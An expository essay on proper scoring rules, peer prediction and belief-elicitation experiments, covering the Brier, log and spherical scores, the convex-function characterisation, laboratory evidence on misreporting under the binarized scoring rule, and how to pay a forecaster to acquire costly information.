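# Scoring Rules, Peer Prediction and Mechanism Design: Measurements That Reward Honesty

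## Scoring rules, incentives and the assumptions behind them

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade forecasts, economists and psychologists use them to pay people for their opinions, and machine-learning researchers use them as training objectives. In economists' terms, the agent is the person, firm or computer program whose report earns the score, and the principal is the party that wants the information and sets the payment. Under some scoring rules, an agent maximizes its expected score by stating the probability it really holds. A design is incentive compatible if honesty is the agent's best choice under stated assumptions, and most of the difficulty of the subject lies in those assumptions.

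Suppose a forecaster believes that rain tomorrow has probability 0.7, and her employer docks her pay by the absolute difference between the probability she reports and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. If she reports 0.7, she loses 0.3 when it rains and 0.7 when it does not, so her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she reports 1, she loses nothing when it rains and 1 when it does not, so her expected loss is only 0.3. In general, the expected loss from reporting q is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. A colleague who believes 0.51 should also report 1, and one who believes 0.49 should report 0, so the employer learns only whether each forecaster thinks rain is more likely than not.

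Squaring the error changes this. The expected loss becomes 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², whose slope, 2q − 1.4, is zero at q = 0.7. For any belief p, the same algebra gives an expected loss of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects the uncertainty of the weather, and her report doesn't affect it. The second is a penalty for departing from her belief, and it is zero only if she reports honestly. The penalty is small when her report is close to her belief, though. Stating 0.8 instead of 0.7 adds 0.01 to her expected loss.

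The squared error is called the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau. Brier complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that forecasters under an arbitrary grading scheme drift into "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the grade than to analyse the weather. His formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the single squared error commonly used today. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who could not tell one occasion from another, but knew the overall frequency, would have stated 0.3 every time and scored 0.42. Border remarks in *Convexity and incentive design*, a set of lecture notes, that writers generally credit Brier with the first rule of this kind but that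 his argument is hard to follow. Brier works out the best constant forecast over a run of days, using the frequency of rain where he should have used the forecaster's belief, though the algebra is the same.

Brier also compared 85 probability forecasts of rain with the outcomes. When the stated probability was 0.8 or higher, it rained about half the time. The forecasts were poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities did not match the observed frequencies. A payment rule gives a forecaster a reason to state her beliefs, but those beliefs may still be wrong.

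### Proper and strictly proper rules

S(q, x) is the score of a report q when the outcome is x, where x = 1 for rain and x = 0 for no rain. Higher scores are better, so the Brier score takes a minus sign when used as a reward. An agent who believes rain has probability p and reports q expects a score of p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0). The rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report has a higher expected score than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least as far back as I. J. Good in 1952.

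Only a strictly proper rule gives the truth a higher expected score than every lie. A flat fee is proper, as Border notes, because no lie earns more than the truth, but no lie earns less either. A rule that pays 1 whenever the outcome the agent called more likely occurs has the same weakness. The forecaster with belief 0.7 expects the same payment from stating 0.51, 0.7 or 1.

Three strictly proper rules recur throughout the literature:

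- The Brier score, as a reward, is −(x − q)².
- The log score, which Good proposed, is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened: ln q after rain, ln(1 − q) after a dry day.
- The spherical score is that same probability divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²).

For a belief p and a report q, the expected log score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. For the spherical score, the belief can be drawn as an arrow with coordinates (p, 1 − p) and the report as an arrow with coordinates (q, 1 − q). The expected score is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is highest when they point the same way. Since the coordinates of each arrow add up to 1, this happens only when q = p.

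For the forecaster who believes 0.7, the expected scores come out as follows, with absolute error for comparison (all but the spherical score are at most zero, and higher is better):

| Report | Absolute error | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.707 |
| 0.7 | −0.42 | −0.21 | −0.611 | 0.762 |
| 0.9 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.765 | 0.729 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.700 |

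Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7. Under the log score, reporting 1 exposes her to an infinite loss, because she has given probability zero to an outcome she thinks could happen. Under the Brier score, reporting either 0.5 or 0.9 raises her expected loss by 0.04. Gneiting and Raftery credit Leonard Savage's 1971 paper with showing that if reporting q while believing p always adds the same expected loss as reporting p while believing q, then that added loss must be a multiple of the squared difference between p and q.

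With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only strictly proper rule, up to rescaling, that depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. The Brier score also depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability over the other outcomes. Suppose A happens. A forecaster who gave (0.5, 0.5, 0) to A, B and C has a total squared error of 0.5, and one who gave (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) has about 0.45. The second gets the better Brier score despite having given A a lower probability. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* examines how the three rules rank forecasters after the fact and concludes that the quadratic (Brier) and spherical rules do poorly compared with the logarithmic rule.

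A proper rule stays proper if the principal multiplies it by a positive number or adds a fixed fee. Some other changes that look harmless make it improper. For example, the square root of the Brier score for a single event is absolute error, which again rewards exaggeration. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the greatest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier version the gain from hedging fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

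### The convex curve behind every proper rule

There are infinitely many proper rules, and the same kind of graph can represent them all. The horizontal axis shows the agent's belief p that it will rain, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows its expected score. Under the Brier rule, a report of 0.7 earns −0.49 on a dry day and −0.09 in rain. The expected score for this report is the average of these two scores, weighted by p, so it forms a straight line from −0.49 at the left edge to −0.09 at the right. Every other possible report also has a straight line, and an agent with belief p wants the report whose line is highest at p.

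A rule is proper if, for every report q, the line for q is at least as high as every other line at p = q. An honest agent's expected score therefore always lies on the upper edge of the lines. We write G(p) for the height of that edge. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, meaning it can run straight or bend upward but never downward, and the line for each report q is tangent to it at p = q.

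The construction also works backwards. Draw any convex curve G, take its tangent at q, and pay the agent whatever the tangent reads at the two edges of the graph:

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q)

Here G′(q) is the slope of the tangent. A convex curve never goes below its tangents, so no other report can have a higher expected score than the honest one. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point and the rule is strictly proper.

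For the Brier score, the curve is G(p) = −p(1 − p). Its tangent at 0.7 has slope 0.4 and meets the edges at −0.49 and −0.09, the two possible scores for that report. The log score comes from p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the negative of Shannon's entropy, and the spherical score from √(p² + (1 − p)²). The expected loss from reporting q when you believe p is the vertical drop from the curve at p to the tangent drawn at q. This drop is (p − q)² for the Brier score and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, for the log score. For absolute error, by contrast, all the lines cross at a single point, at belief 0.5 and score −0.5. The two steepest lines, for reports 0 and 1, form a V, and the line for every report in between lies beneath the V except at the crossing point.

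This correspondence between proper rules and convex functions is the theorem of McCarthy and Savage. John McCarthy, better known as a computer scientist, published it in 1956, though Border says he gave no proof. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) reports that McCarthy's version held for finitely many outcomes, that Hendrickson and Buehler extended it in 1971 to continuous distributions on the real line, and that Gneiting and Raftery completed it. Savage called his own version "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery supplied the missing rigour. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that Gleason had found an error in the 1956 paper affecting the case of just two possible weathers, and that he never understood exactly what was at issue. The picture shows this two-weather case, and the later proofs cover it, so the error no longer matters.

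### A score as a bundle of decisions

The convex curve determines which rules are proper, but Mark Schervish's 1989 theorem is more useful to a principal who has to choose one. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) builds the theorem up from a single decision, in which Alice must choose whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 if it rains and 2 if it does not. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If she believes it will rain with probability p, her expected loss is 2 − p with the umbrella and 4p without it, so she should take it when p is above 2/5.

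Her decision depends only on whether her probability of rain is above or below 2/5. Rain brings a loss of at least 1 whatever she does, so we can ignore that part. Beyond it, she loses 3 if she is caught without the umbrella and 2 if she carries it for nothing. We can score a stated probability by the loss from the act it leads to. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, since 0.5 and 0.9 lead to the same act and the same loss.

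Suppose there are many such decisions, each with its own threshold t, and give each threshold a weight m(t) according to how likely the decision is to arise and how much is at stake. A report of q means acting where the threshold is below q and not acting where it is above q. If it rains, the mistakes are the decisions with thresholds above q, and the total loss is the integral of (1 − t)m(t) from q to 1. If it stays dry, the mistakes are the decisions with thresholds below q, and the total loss is the integral of t·m(t) from 0 to q. Every such weighting gives a proper rule, and by Schervish's theorem every proper rule for a yes-or-no event arises this way, with some technical exceptions. The rule is strictly proper exactly when every interval of thresholds, however short, has some weight.

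This is why honest reporting maximizes a forecaster's expected score. If she believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.9, she changes only the decisions with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, and by her own belief each of those changes is a mistake. If the thresholds in some interval carry no weight, she can move her report within that interval without affecting her score.

If the rule is smooth, the converse is only slightly harder to prove, and *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof. An agent with belief t maximizes its expected score by reporting t, so the slope there is zero: t·S′(t, 1) + (1 − t)·S′(t, 0) = 0, where the primes mark the rate of change as the report moves. Rearranging gives S′(t, 1)/(1 − t) = −S′(t, 0)/t, and this common value is the weight m(t). It is also the curvature of G at t, so the bowl bends sharply where the principal has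 put a lot of weight on decisions with thresholds near that point.

The three standard rules weight thresholds differently. The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. The log score gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. The spherical score gives nearly three times as much weight to one half as to either end. Levinstein suggests that something like the log score suits the chance that one's house burns down, because 0.01 and 0.0001 call for very different insurance. However, the log score also distinguishes one in a million from one in ten million, a difference no householder would act on. The spherical score may fit rain better, if hardly anyone's plans depend on whether the chance is 0.03 or 0.06. Levinstein's weights describe the decisions Alice herself expects to face, but a principal buying a forecast can set them according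 to its own decisions. Honest reporting is optimal under any positive weights, but the choice of weights affects how much the agent loses by being wrong, and therefore where it gains most from being careful.

### Guarantees that depend on other agents

Under the Brier score, a forecaster's pay depends only on her report and the weather, so she does best by reporting her belief, whatever her colleagues say. In game theory, this makes honesty a dominant strategy. The principal also does not need to know how she arrived at 0.7. A principal can accidentally lose the guarantee of honesty by offering a single prize for the best Brier score among ten forecasters, because each forecaster's pay then depends on the other nine.

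A scoring rule needs ground truth, which is the actual outcome or correct answer. If the principal cannot check it, they can instead compare agents' reports with one another, but then an agent's best report generally depends on what the others report. The guarantee is then usually that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by being dishonest if all the others are honest.

Border sets out the standard model for such situations, which the economist John Harsanyi proposed in the 1960s. Nature moves first and gives each agent a private piece of information, drawn from known probabilities. In problems of honest reporting, this information is the agent's signal, which it observes and could report, such as a referee's impression of a manuscript. A strategy assigns a report to every signal the agent might receive. The common prior is the assumption that all agents start from the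 same probabilities over the states of the world and the signals, so each can work out from its own signal what the others probably observed.

Suppose two inspectors examine the same machine, which is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and each independently forms the right impression with probability 0.8. An inspector whose impression is "faulty" expects the other to share it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the principal pays 1 for matching reports and the other inspector is honest, honesty earns 0.68 on average and lying earns 0.32, so honesty is an equilibrium. But both inspectors saying "sound" every time is also an equilibrium. It earns each of them 1 but is uninformative, meaning that the reports do not depend on the signals, so the principal learns nothing about the machine. If nine machines in ten are sound, honesty is no longer an equilibrium. An inspector whose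 impression is "faulty" should still expect the other's to be "sound" with probability about 0.62, and so does better to say "sound" too.

According to the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of a mechanism, a designer can build a second mechanism in which honestly reporting private information is an equilibrium with the same outcome. But the second mechanism may also have other equilibria, and the agents may prefer those.

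### What the guarantees take for granted

No experiment can refute a theorem about expected scores, but the agents a principal deals with may not meet the theorem's assumptions. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) describes a wide gap between the theoretical and empirical literature, and notes that theorists themselves stress the need for strong auxiliary assumptions. Five of these assumptions matter most.

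The agent must care only about the expected score. Border's forecaster is risk neutral, so she is indifferent between 50 for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing. People who dislike risk will tend to shade a Brier-scored report towards one half. The agent also must not gain from the report in any way other than through the score. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, but she also sells umbrellas, and her profit, in the units of the score, is 0.2 times the probability she announces. She then maximises −(q − 0.7)² + 0.2q and reports 0.8. If the principal multiplies the score by ten, she reports 0.71. A larger multiplier shrinks the distortion but never removes it, because a small enough exaggeration always lowers her expected score by less than it adds to her profit.

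The analysis also assumes that the forecaster already has her information. A forecaster who has not looked at a chart all week and reports the season's long-run frequency of rain is being honest. Whether she will make the effort to learn more is a separate question. McCarthy (1956) considered how to pay a weatherman so that he would carry out the costly experiments his client would want.

Collusion, in which agents coordinate on dishonest reports that raise their scores, is an obvious danger when reports are scored against each other. It can also work when the principal sees the outcome. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.6 and 0.8, and both are scored with the Brier rule. If they report honestly, their combined score is −0.20 if it rains and −1.00 if it stays dry. If both report 0.7 instead, the totals are −0.18 and −0.98, so together they gain 0.02 in either case and can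 divide it afterwards. The rule guarantees that honesty maximizes each forecaster's own expected score, but not the combined score of a pair who share their pay.

The agent must not be able to affect the outcome or the instrument that records it. Levinstein states explicitly that neither Alice's belief nor her umbrella changes the chance of rain. That assumption is reasonable for rain, but a central bank that announces a high probability of a bank run may help cause one. A forecaster who can tamper with the instrument could state a probability of 1 for rain and then pour water into the rain gauge. She would get a perfect score, whereas an honest forecast would have given her a penalty of 0.21 on average.

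Finally, the agent has to choose the report with the best expected score, so it must either know the rule and calculate that report, or learn it from experience. Brier thought that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones would soon learn from experience that he was "fooling nobody but himself". This is about right for such a large exaggeration. If the true chance is 0.7 every day, a forecaster comparing reports of 1 and 0.7 would need around 37 days for the average difference in score to reach twice its standard error. Comparing reports of 0.8 and 0.7 would take nearer 340 days, and the exaggerated report would score better on seven days out of ten.

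## Laboratory subjects paid for their beliefs

Economists often pay laboratory participants to state their beliefs, such as how likely another player is to cooperate. For a long time, they usually used the Brier score to set the cash payment. An honest report earns the highest average payment under this score, but a risk-averse person also cares how much the payment varies, and so may not report honestly.

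Suppose an experimenter has picked either a red urn or a blue one, and a participant believes the urn is red with probability 0.7. The experimenter will pay her $8 times one minus the squared error. If she reports 0.7, she gets $7.28 if the urn is red and $4.08 if it is blue, or $6.32 on average. If she reports 0.5, she gets $6 either way. As Holt points out in *Belief elicitation and learning* (2026), a risk-averse person can remove all the risk by reporting 0.5, and here that costs her only 32 cents on average. Someone less averse to risk will report a number between 0.5 and 0.7. If the participant's utility is the square root of her payment, her best report is about 0.65, and the experimenter cannot tell her apart from a risk-neutral participant who believes the probability is 0.65.

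### Paying in chances of a prize

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, proposed a fix in which the participant wins a fixed prize if her squared error is smaller than a random number, and gets a smaller prize or nothing otherwise. If the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a report of q wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² when the urn is red and 1 − q² when it is blue. Her overall chance of winning is one minus her expected squared error, so it is highest when she reports her belief. Since she gets either $8 or nothing, her expected utility rises linearly with her chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk. In the lecture notes *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy traces the idea of paying in probabilities to Savage's 1971 paper and earlier work.

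Wilson and Vespa showed that an experimenter can also apply the rule by drawing two random numbers, without mentioning squares. The participant wins if the urn is red and her report exceeds the smaller number, or if the urn is blue and her report is below the larger one.

The repair still assumes that the participant combines her belief about the urn with her chance of winning in each case, treating 0.7 × 91% + 0.3 × 51% as a single 79% chance. Economists call this reducing a compound lottery, and Healy describes the experimental evidence that people do it as mostly negative. Early tests of the rule were still encouraging. In the published version of *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui found that reports were closer to the true probabilities than under the cash Brier score. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, obtained the same result when each participant saw only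 one of the two rules. These results show an improvement over the cash Brier score, but many participants could still have been misreporting.

### Asking for a number the participant already has

To count misreports, an experimenter has to know what the participants believe, so Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told participants a probability and then asked them to report it. Undergraduates in Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn, and learned that the computer would select the red one with a chance of, for example, three in ten. They used a slider to state the probability that the selected urn was red. They then saw two balls drawn from that urn, one at a time, and revised their answer after each. Everyone did this ten times, with an $8 prize under the binarized rule.

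Each treatment had about 60 participants, all of whom read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning. The treatments differed in what else participants learned about the payments. In the Information treatment, participants saw the chance of winning with each urn as they moved the slider. A second group also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. The No-Information group saw no figures, and only one of its 60 members later accepted the offer to see the payment details. A Feedback group started with no figures but learned after each round what chance of winning its reports had earned. A Description group read how the two random numbers worked, without figures.

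The table gives the percentage of first answers that differed from the stated probability. The last two columns exclude stated probabilities of 0.5 and show how often participants moved towards 0.5 or towards the nearer of 0 and 1. The few remaining misreports were on the opposite side of 0.5 from the stated probability.

| Treatment | All | Stated 0.5 | Stated 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.8 | Towards 0.5 | Towards nearer end |
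|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| Calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| Description | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| No Information | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 15.4 |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2 | 25.5 | 40.6 | 8.7 | 27.5 |

People in the Information group, who could see exactly what honesty paid, were more than twice as likely to misreport a probability other than 0.5 as people in the No-Information group, who had only the experimenters' word for it. The misreports were off by 17 points on average. Only 15% of the Information group gave the stated probability in all ten rounds, against 50% of the No-Information group. When the stated probability was 0.5, seeing the payoffs made almost no difference.

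The pattern was weaker in the later answers, for which participants had to work out a probability from the balls they had seen. With the figures on screen, 33% of answers were off by more than 15 points, compared with 25–28% in most other conditions.

### Eight cents for ten points

Under the rule, small misreports cost participants very little. A participant who believes 0.7 and reports 0.6 lowers her chance of winning from 79% to 78%, an expected loss of 8 cents on an $8 prize. In Pittsburgh the expected loss was only about half a cent, because the experimenters paid for one of the three answers in each of two rounds out of ten, so any given answer had a one in fifteen chance of counting.

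A different formula would not help much. Healy shows that among proper rules that pay in chances of a prize, the binarized Brier score has the largest minimum incentive. Chances have to stay between 0 and 100%, so every tangent to the convex curve has a slope between −1 and 1. The curve's slope can therefore rise by at most 2 between belief 0 and belief 1. The Brier curve spreads this rise evenly, and a curve that bends more sharply at some beliefs has to bend less at others. An experimenter who wants a stronger incentive at every belief has to offer a bigger prize.

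Moving from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the participant's overall chance of winning by one point, but she sees two larger changes on the screen. Her chance falls from 91% to 84% if the urn is red and rises from 51% to 64% if it is blue, so she loses 7 points in the likely case and gains 13 in the unlikely one. Someone who doesn't weigh the two cases by their probabilities, or who wants to be reasonably safe in both, will find this attractive. Healy observes that every smooth proper rule has this asymmetry, because an honest report of 0.7 is optimal only if a small step down gains 7/3 as much in the unlikely case as it loses in the likely one.

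### A test of incentives on actual behavior

Danz and colleagues conclude that an incentive-compatible rule should also be behaviorally incentive compatible, meaning that real people facing its incentives tell the truth. They propose two minimum conditions. Telling participants about the incentives should make them more honest, and most participants should pick the theoretically best option when they choose directly among the payments, with no mention of beliefs.

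The binarized rule fails the first condition in the table above. To test the second, the experimenters offered 162 people a menu of eleven pairs of lottery tickets. In one pair, the red ticket had a 96% chance of winning and the blue ticket 36%. Participants knew that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20% or 30%, depending on their group. In the 20% group, about half chose a pair closer to equal chances than the best one, and another fifth chose one further from equal chances, so at most 30% chose the best pair. In the other group, at most 43% did. Nobody had told these participants which pair was best, so some may have failed to work it out, but a rule that depends on its incentives has to work for them too.

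Participants who are honest out of habit can report accurately even if a rule's incentives contribute nothing, which leaves little improvement for the first condition to detect. Habitual honesty doesn't affect the second condition, in which participants choose directly among the payments. A later review by the same economists, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), sorts the experimental literature into these indirect and direct tests and concludes that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs are not behaviorally incentive compatible.

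Misreports of this kind could change what a study concludes. Danz and colleagues reran a 2007 experiment in which men chose to compete in a tournament more often than women who performed equally well, partly because the men were more confident. Without payment figures, men rated their chance of winning 15 percentage points higher than women did, and allowing for confidence shrank the entry gap from 26 points to 15. With the figures, the confidence gap was 4 points, not significantly different from zero, and allowing for confidence did not shrink the entry gap. This fits the theory that payment figures pull confident people's reports towards the middle. However, the samples had only 74 and 68 people, and the difference between the two confidence gaps, 11 points with a standard error of about 8, could easily be due to chance.

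### Why people misreport

Some of the misreporting was unrelated to the payments. Even in the No-Information group, about 20% of answers to uneven probabilities were wrong, perhaps because participants misunderstood the question or distrusted it. Danz and colleagues attribute 38% of the Information group's misreports to such causes, 25% to a failure to combine the two lotteries, and 37% to something else about the incentives. The last two figures are rough because they are accurate only if the calculator solved the problem for everyone who could not combine the lotteries. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking benefited most from the calculator, so the 25% is probably too low.

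Flat incentives mean that participants lose little money by misreporting, but they can't explain the direction of the misreports, since for someone who believes 0.7, reporting 0.8 costs exactly as much as reporting 0.6. The wish to be safe whether or not the event happens can explain it. One participant wrote of staying at 50 because "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways". Ordinary risk aversion is an unlikely explanation, because the binarized rule removes its effect in theory and participants' measured risk attitudes did not predict their misreports.

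The Feedback treatment fits this account less well than Danz and colleagues suggest. Misreports rose as participants learned what their answers had earned, but in the last two rounds misreports moved towards the nearer extreme three times as often as towards 0.5. Participants who saw one result at a time may have been responding to the previous outcome rather than playing safe.

The layout of the screen may also matter. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel had participants answer alone and in pairs that had to agree on a number, then read the pairs' messages for signs of deliberate misreporting. Among people answering alone under the binarized rule, only 3.4% gave a wrong answer when the correct probability was 0.6, but 15.2% did for a fair coin. Few pairs discussed shading their answers. According to the slides, 8 of 61 pairs under the binarized rule departed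 from a belief they had stated, but Healy's lecture notes, updated in March 2026, list only one. The rewards here were half as steep as in Pittsburgh, so a flat incentive is evidently not enough to make people misreport.

Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh slider contributed to the misreporting by making exact answers harder, and that the changing payment figures beneath it may have distracted subjects from the question. But the No-Information group used the same slider, and even when Danz and colleagues ignored errors of up to five points, the Information group misreported 40.6% of uneven probabilities. The distraction theory is harder to dismiss. However, Healy and Kagel's two simple probability questions had answers of 0.5 and 0.6, where playing safe by moving toward 0.5 changes the report little. The Pittsburgh effect appeared at 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8.

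Healy and Kagel also ran an online version with typed answers, which they call a "robust replication" rather than an exact one. They conclude that the result is sensitive to the interface. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the pull towards the center, but they reanalyzed the original Pittsburgh data, so their result does not show whether the pull would occur with other screens. Together, these findings suggest that visible payment figures can draw people away from the truth, and that how often they do depends on the presentation.

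### Price lists, plain questions and coarser questions

A price list breaks the report into simple choices. In each of 100 rows, the participant chooses between $8 if the urn is red and $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The row where she switches to the stated chance reveals her belief. The experimenter then picks one row at random and pays her according to her choice in it. If she lies, she gets the option she likes less in some rows. She never has to combine her belief with another probability, so honesty is optimal under weaker assumptions than the binarized rule needs.

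The price list's drawback is an even flatter incentive. If each row is equally likely to count, reporting 0.6 instead of 0.7 costs 4 cents rather than 8. In Healy and Kagel's experiment, the two methods performed about equally well. The price list is one form of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which compares a stated probability with a random one. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) found that revealing this mechanism's incentives increased false reports because participants misunderstood the incentives.

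*Belief Elicitation* (Healy and Leo, 2024) reviews these methods and offers guidance on running them. Healy's web page, *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, refers readers to that guide for details. There he recommends the price list, but advises experimenters to explain it in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up, because subjects don't need to see it on the decision screen. Holt also prefers menus of choices to modifying the Brier score.

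Experimenters can also ask for beliefs without rewarding accuracy. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared this approach, called introspection, with the binarized rule and a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. The research centre CRC TRR 190 reports in its summary of the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, that both mechanisms took more time and felt harder, and that neither improved average accuracy. The binarized rule produced systematically larger errors than introspection, even among participants who were good with numbers. This is good evidence against complicated payments when participants only need to repeat or work out a probability that the experimenter has supplied. It is weaker evidence about beliefs that take effort to form, because participants have less reason to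 think when accuracy earns them nothing. Healy and Kagel list noisier answers and more default answers of 50% as the known drawbacks of not paying for accuracy.

Danz and colleagues suggest eliciting only the information a study needs. If a study only needs to know whether a belief exceeds 0.3, the experimenter can offer a choice between $8 if the event happens and a 30% chance of $8. A participant who thinks the event has a 0.7 probability would give up 40 percentage points of their chance of winning, or $3.20 in expectation, by choosing the 30% chance. In terms of Schervish's theorem, this puts all the weight on one threshold. The rule is no longer strictly proper, but the incentive is strong for everyone whose belief is not close to that threshold.

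### Agents that calculate exactly

An agent that always combines the two lotteries correctly and maximizes its chance of winning will report 0.7 when it believes 0.7, however small the penalty for reporting 0.6. The shift towards the center in the Pittsburgh reports is therefore not evidence against using a strictly proper rule on such an agent. An agent with the square-root utility from the start of this section still reports 0.65 under the cash Brier score, even if it calculates perfectly, because it is risk-averse. The binarized rule corrects this. If the agent only maximizes its expected score, the plain Brier score is enough.

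People's honesty under a faulty rule is a poor guide to how an exact maximizer will behave. Healy and Kagel also tried a linear rule that is not proper, under which a report of q wins with probability q if the event happens and 1 − q if it does not. With a belief of 0.6, an honest report wins 52% of the time and a report of 1 wins 60% of the time. That 8-percentage-point gain is eight times the loss from a ten-point misreport under the full binarized rule. An exact maximizer would report 1 every time, but about 90% of people answering alone still reported 0.6.

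Flat incentives remain a problem for an agent that calculates exactly but has an outside stake, because it loses only 8 cents by reporting 0.6 instead of 0.7, and any larger outside gain outweighs that. They are also a problem for an agent that learns by trial and error, and paying in prizes makes this much worse. Under the plain Brier score, such an agent needs about 340 rounds to compare 0.7 with a report ten points away. If it is paid in prizes and sees only whether it won, it needs about 13,500 rounds with each report, because it has to distinguish a 79% chance of winning from a 78% chance.

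## A forecaster who must pay to learn

The experimenters in Pittsburgh told each participant a probability, so the payments only had to get participants to report it honestly. Most forecasters have to work for their information. A strictly proper rule gives them a reason to report what they know, but the reward may be too small to justify that work.

Suppose a mining company is about to drill at a site and asks a geologist for the probability that it holds ore. Both know that half of such sites hold ore. She can answer from what she already knows, or she can pay for a survey that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The company can't see whether she has done the survey. After drilling, it will pay her between 0 and 1, depending on her report and what it found. The survey costs her 0.2 in the same unit.

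If the company pays 1 minus the squared error, a forecaster who reports 0.5 earns 0.75 whatever the drill finds. After a survey she believes either 0.8 or 0.2, and if she reports that belief honestly she earns 0.96 when the survey was right and 0.36 when it was wrong, or 0.84 on average. The survey adds 0.09 to her expected pay but costs 0.2, so she skips it and honestly reports 0.5, and the company learns nothing new.

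Now suppose the company pays 1 if her report was on the right side of one half and 0 if it was on the wrong side. A survey raises her chance of being paid from 50% to 80%, which adds 0.3 to her expected payment. That is 0.1 more than the survey costs, so she buys it.

The company could instead keep the Brier reward and raise the maximum payment from 1 to 2.22, whereas the bet on the right side works with a maximum of 0.67. Even with the bet, the geologist earns 0.53 on average for a survey that cost her 0.2. She could have earned 0.33 by guessing, and the company cannot recover that 0.33 unless it can fine her for being wrong.

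### Why one bet gives the strongest incentive

The value of a signal is the average height of the convex curve G at the beliefs the signal may lead to, minus its height at the prior. For the Brier reward, this is 0.84 − 0.75 = 0.09. For the bet, G is a V with its point at 0.5, and the value is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The limits on the score cap the total rise in the curve's slope. The Brier curve spreads this rise evenly, while the V puts all of it at the prior.

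Schervish's bundle of decisions shows why the position matters. The survey keeps the geologist's belief between 0.2 and 0.8, so it cannot change a decision whose threshold lies outside that range. The Brier score puts 40% of its weight on such decisions, and that weight gives her no incentive to pay for the survey. Inside the range, the survey is worth most to a decision with a threshold of 0.5 and little to one with a threshold of 0.75, because a belief of 0.8 is only slightly above it.

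Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, proved that the V is the best choice in general. Their agent is risk neutral and either buys one signal or does not, and every payment must lie between 0 and 1. Among proper rules, a V with its point at the prior then maximizes the gain from buying. If μ is the prior and q the belief after the signal, the largest possible gain is

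E[max(q − μ, 0)] / max(μ, 1 − μ)

which for the geologist is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. The company needs to know only the prior to choose this rule. The accuracy of the survey affects the size of the incentive, but not which rule is best.

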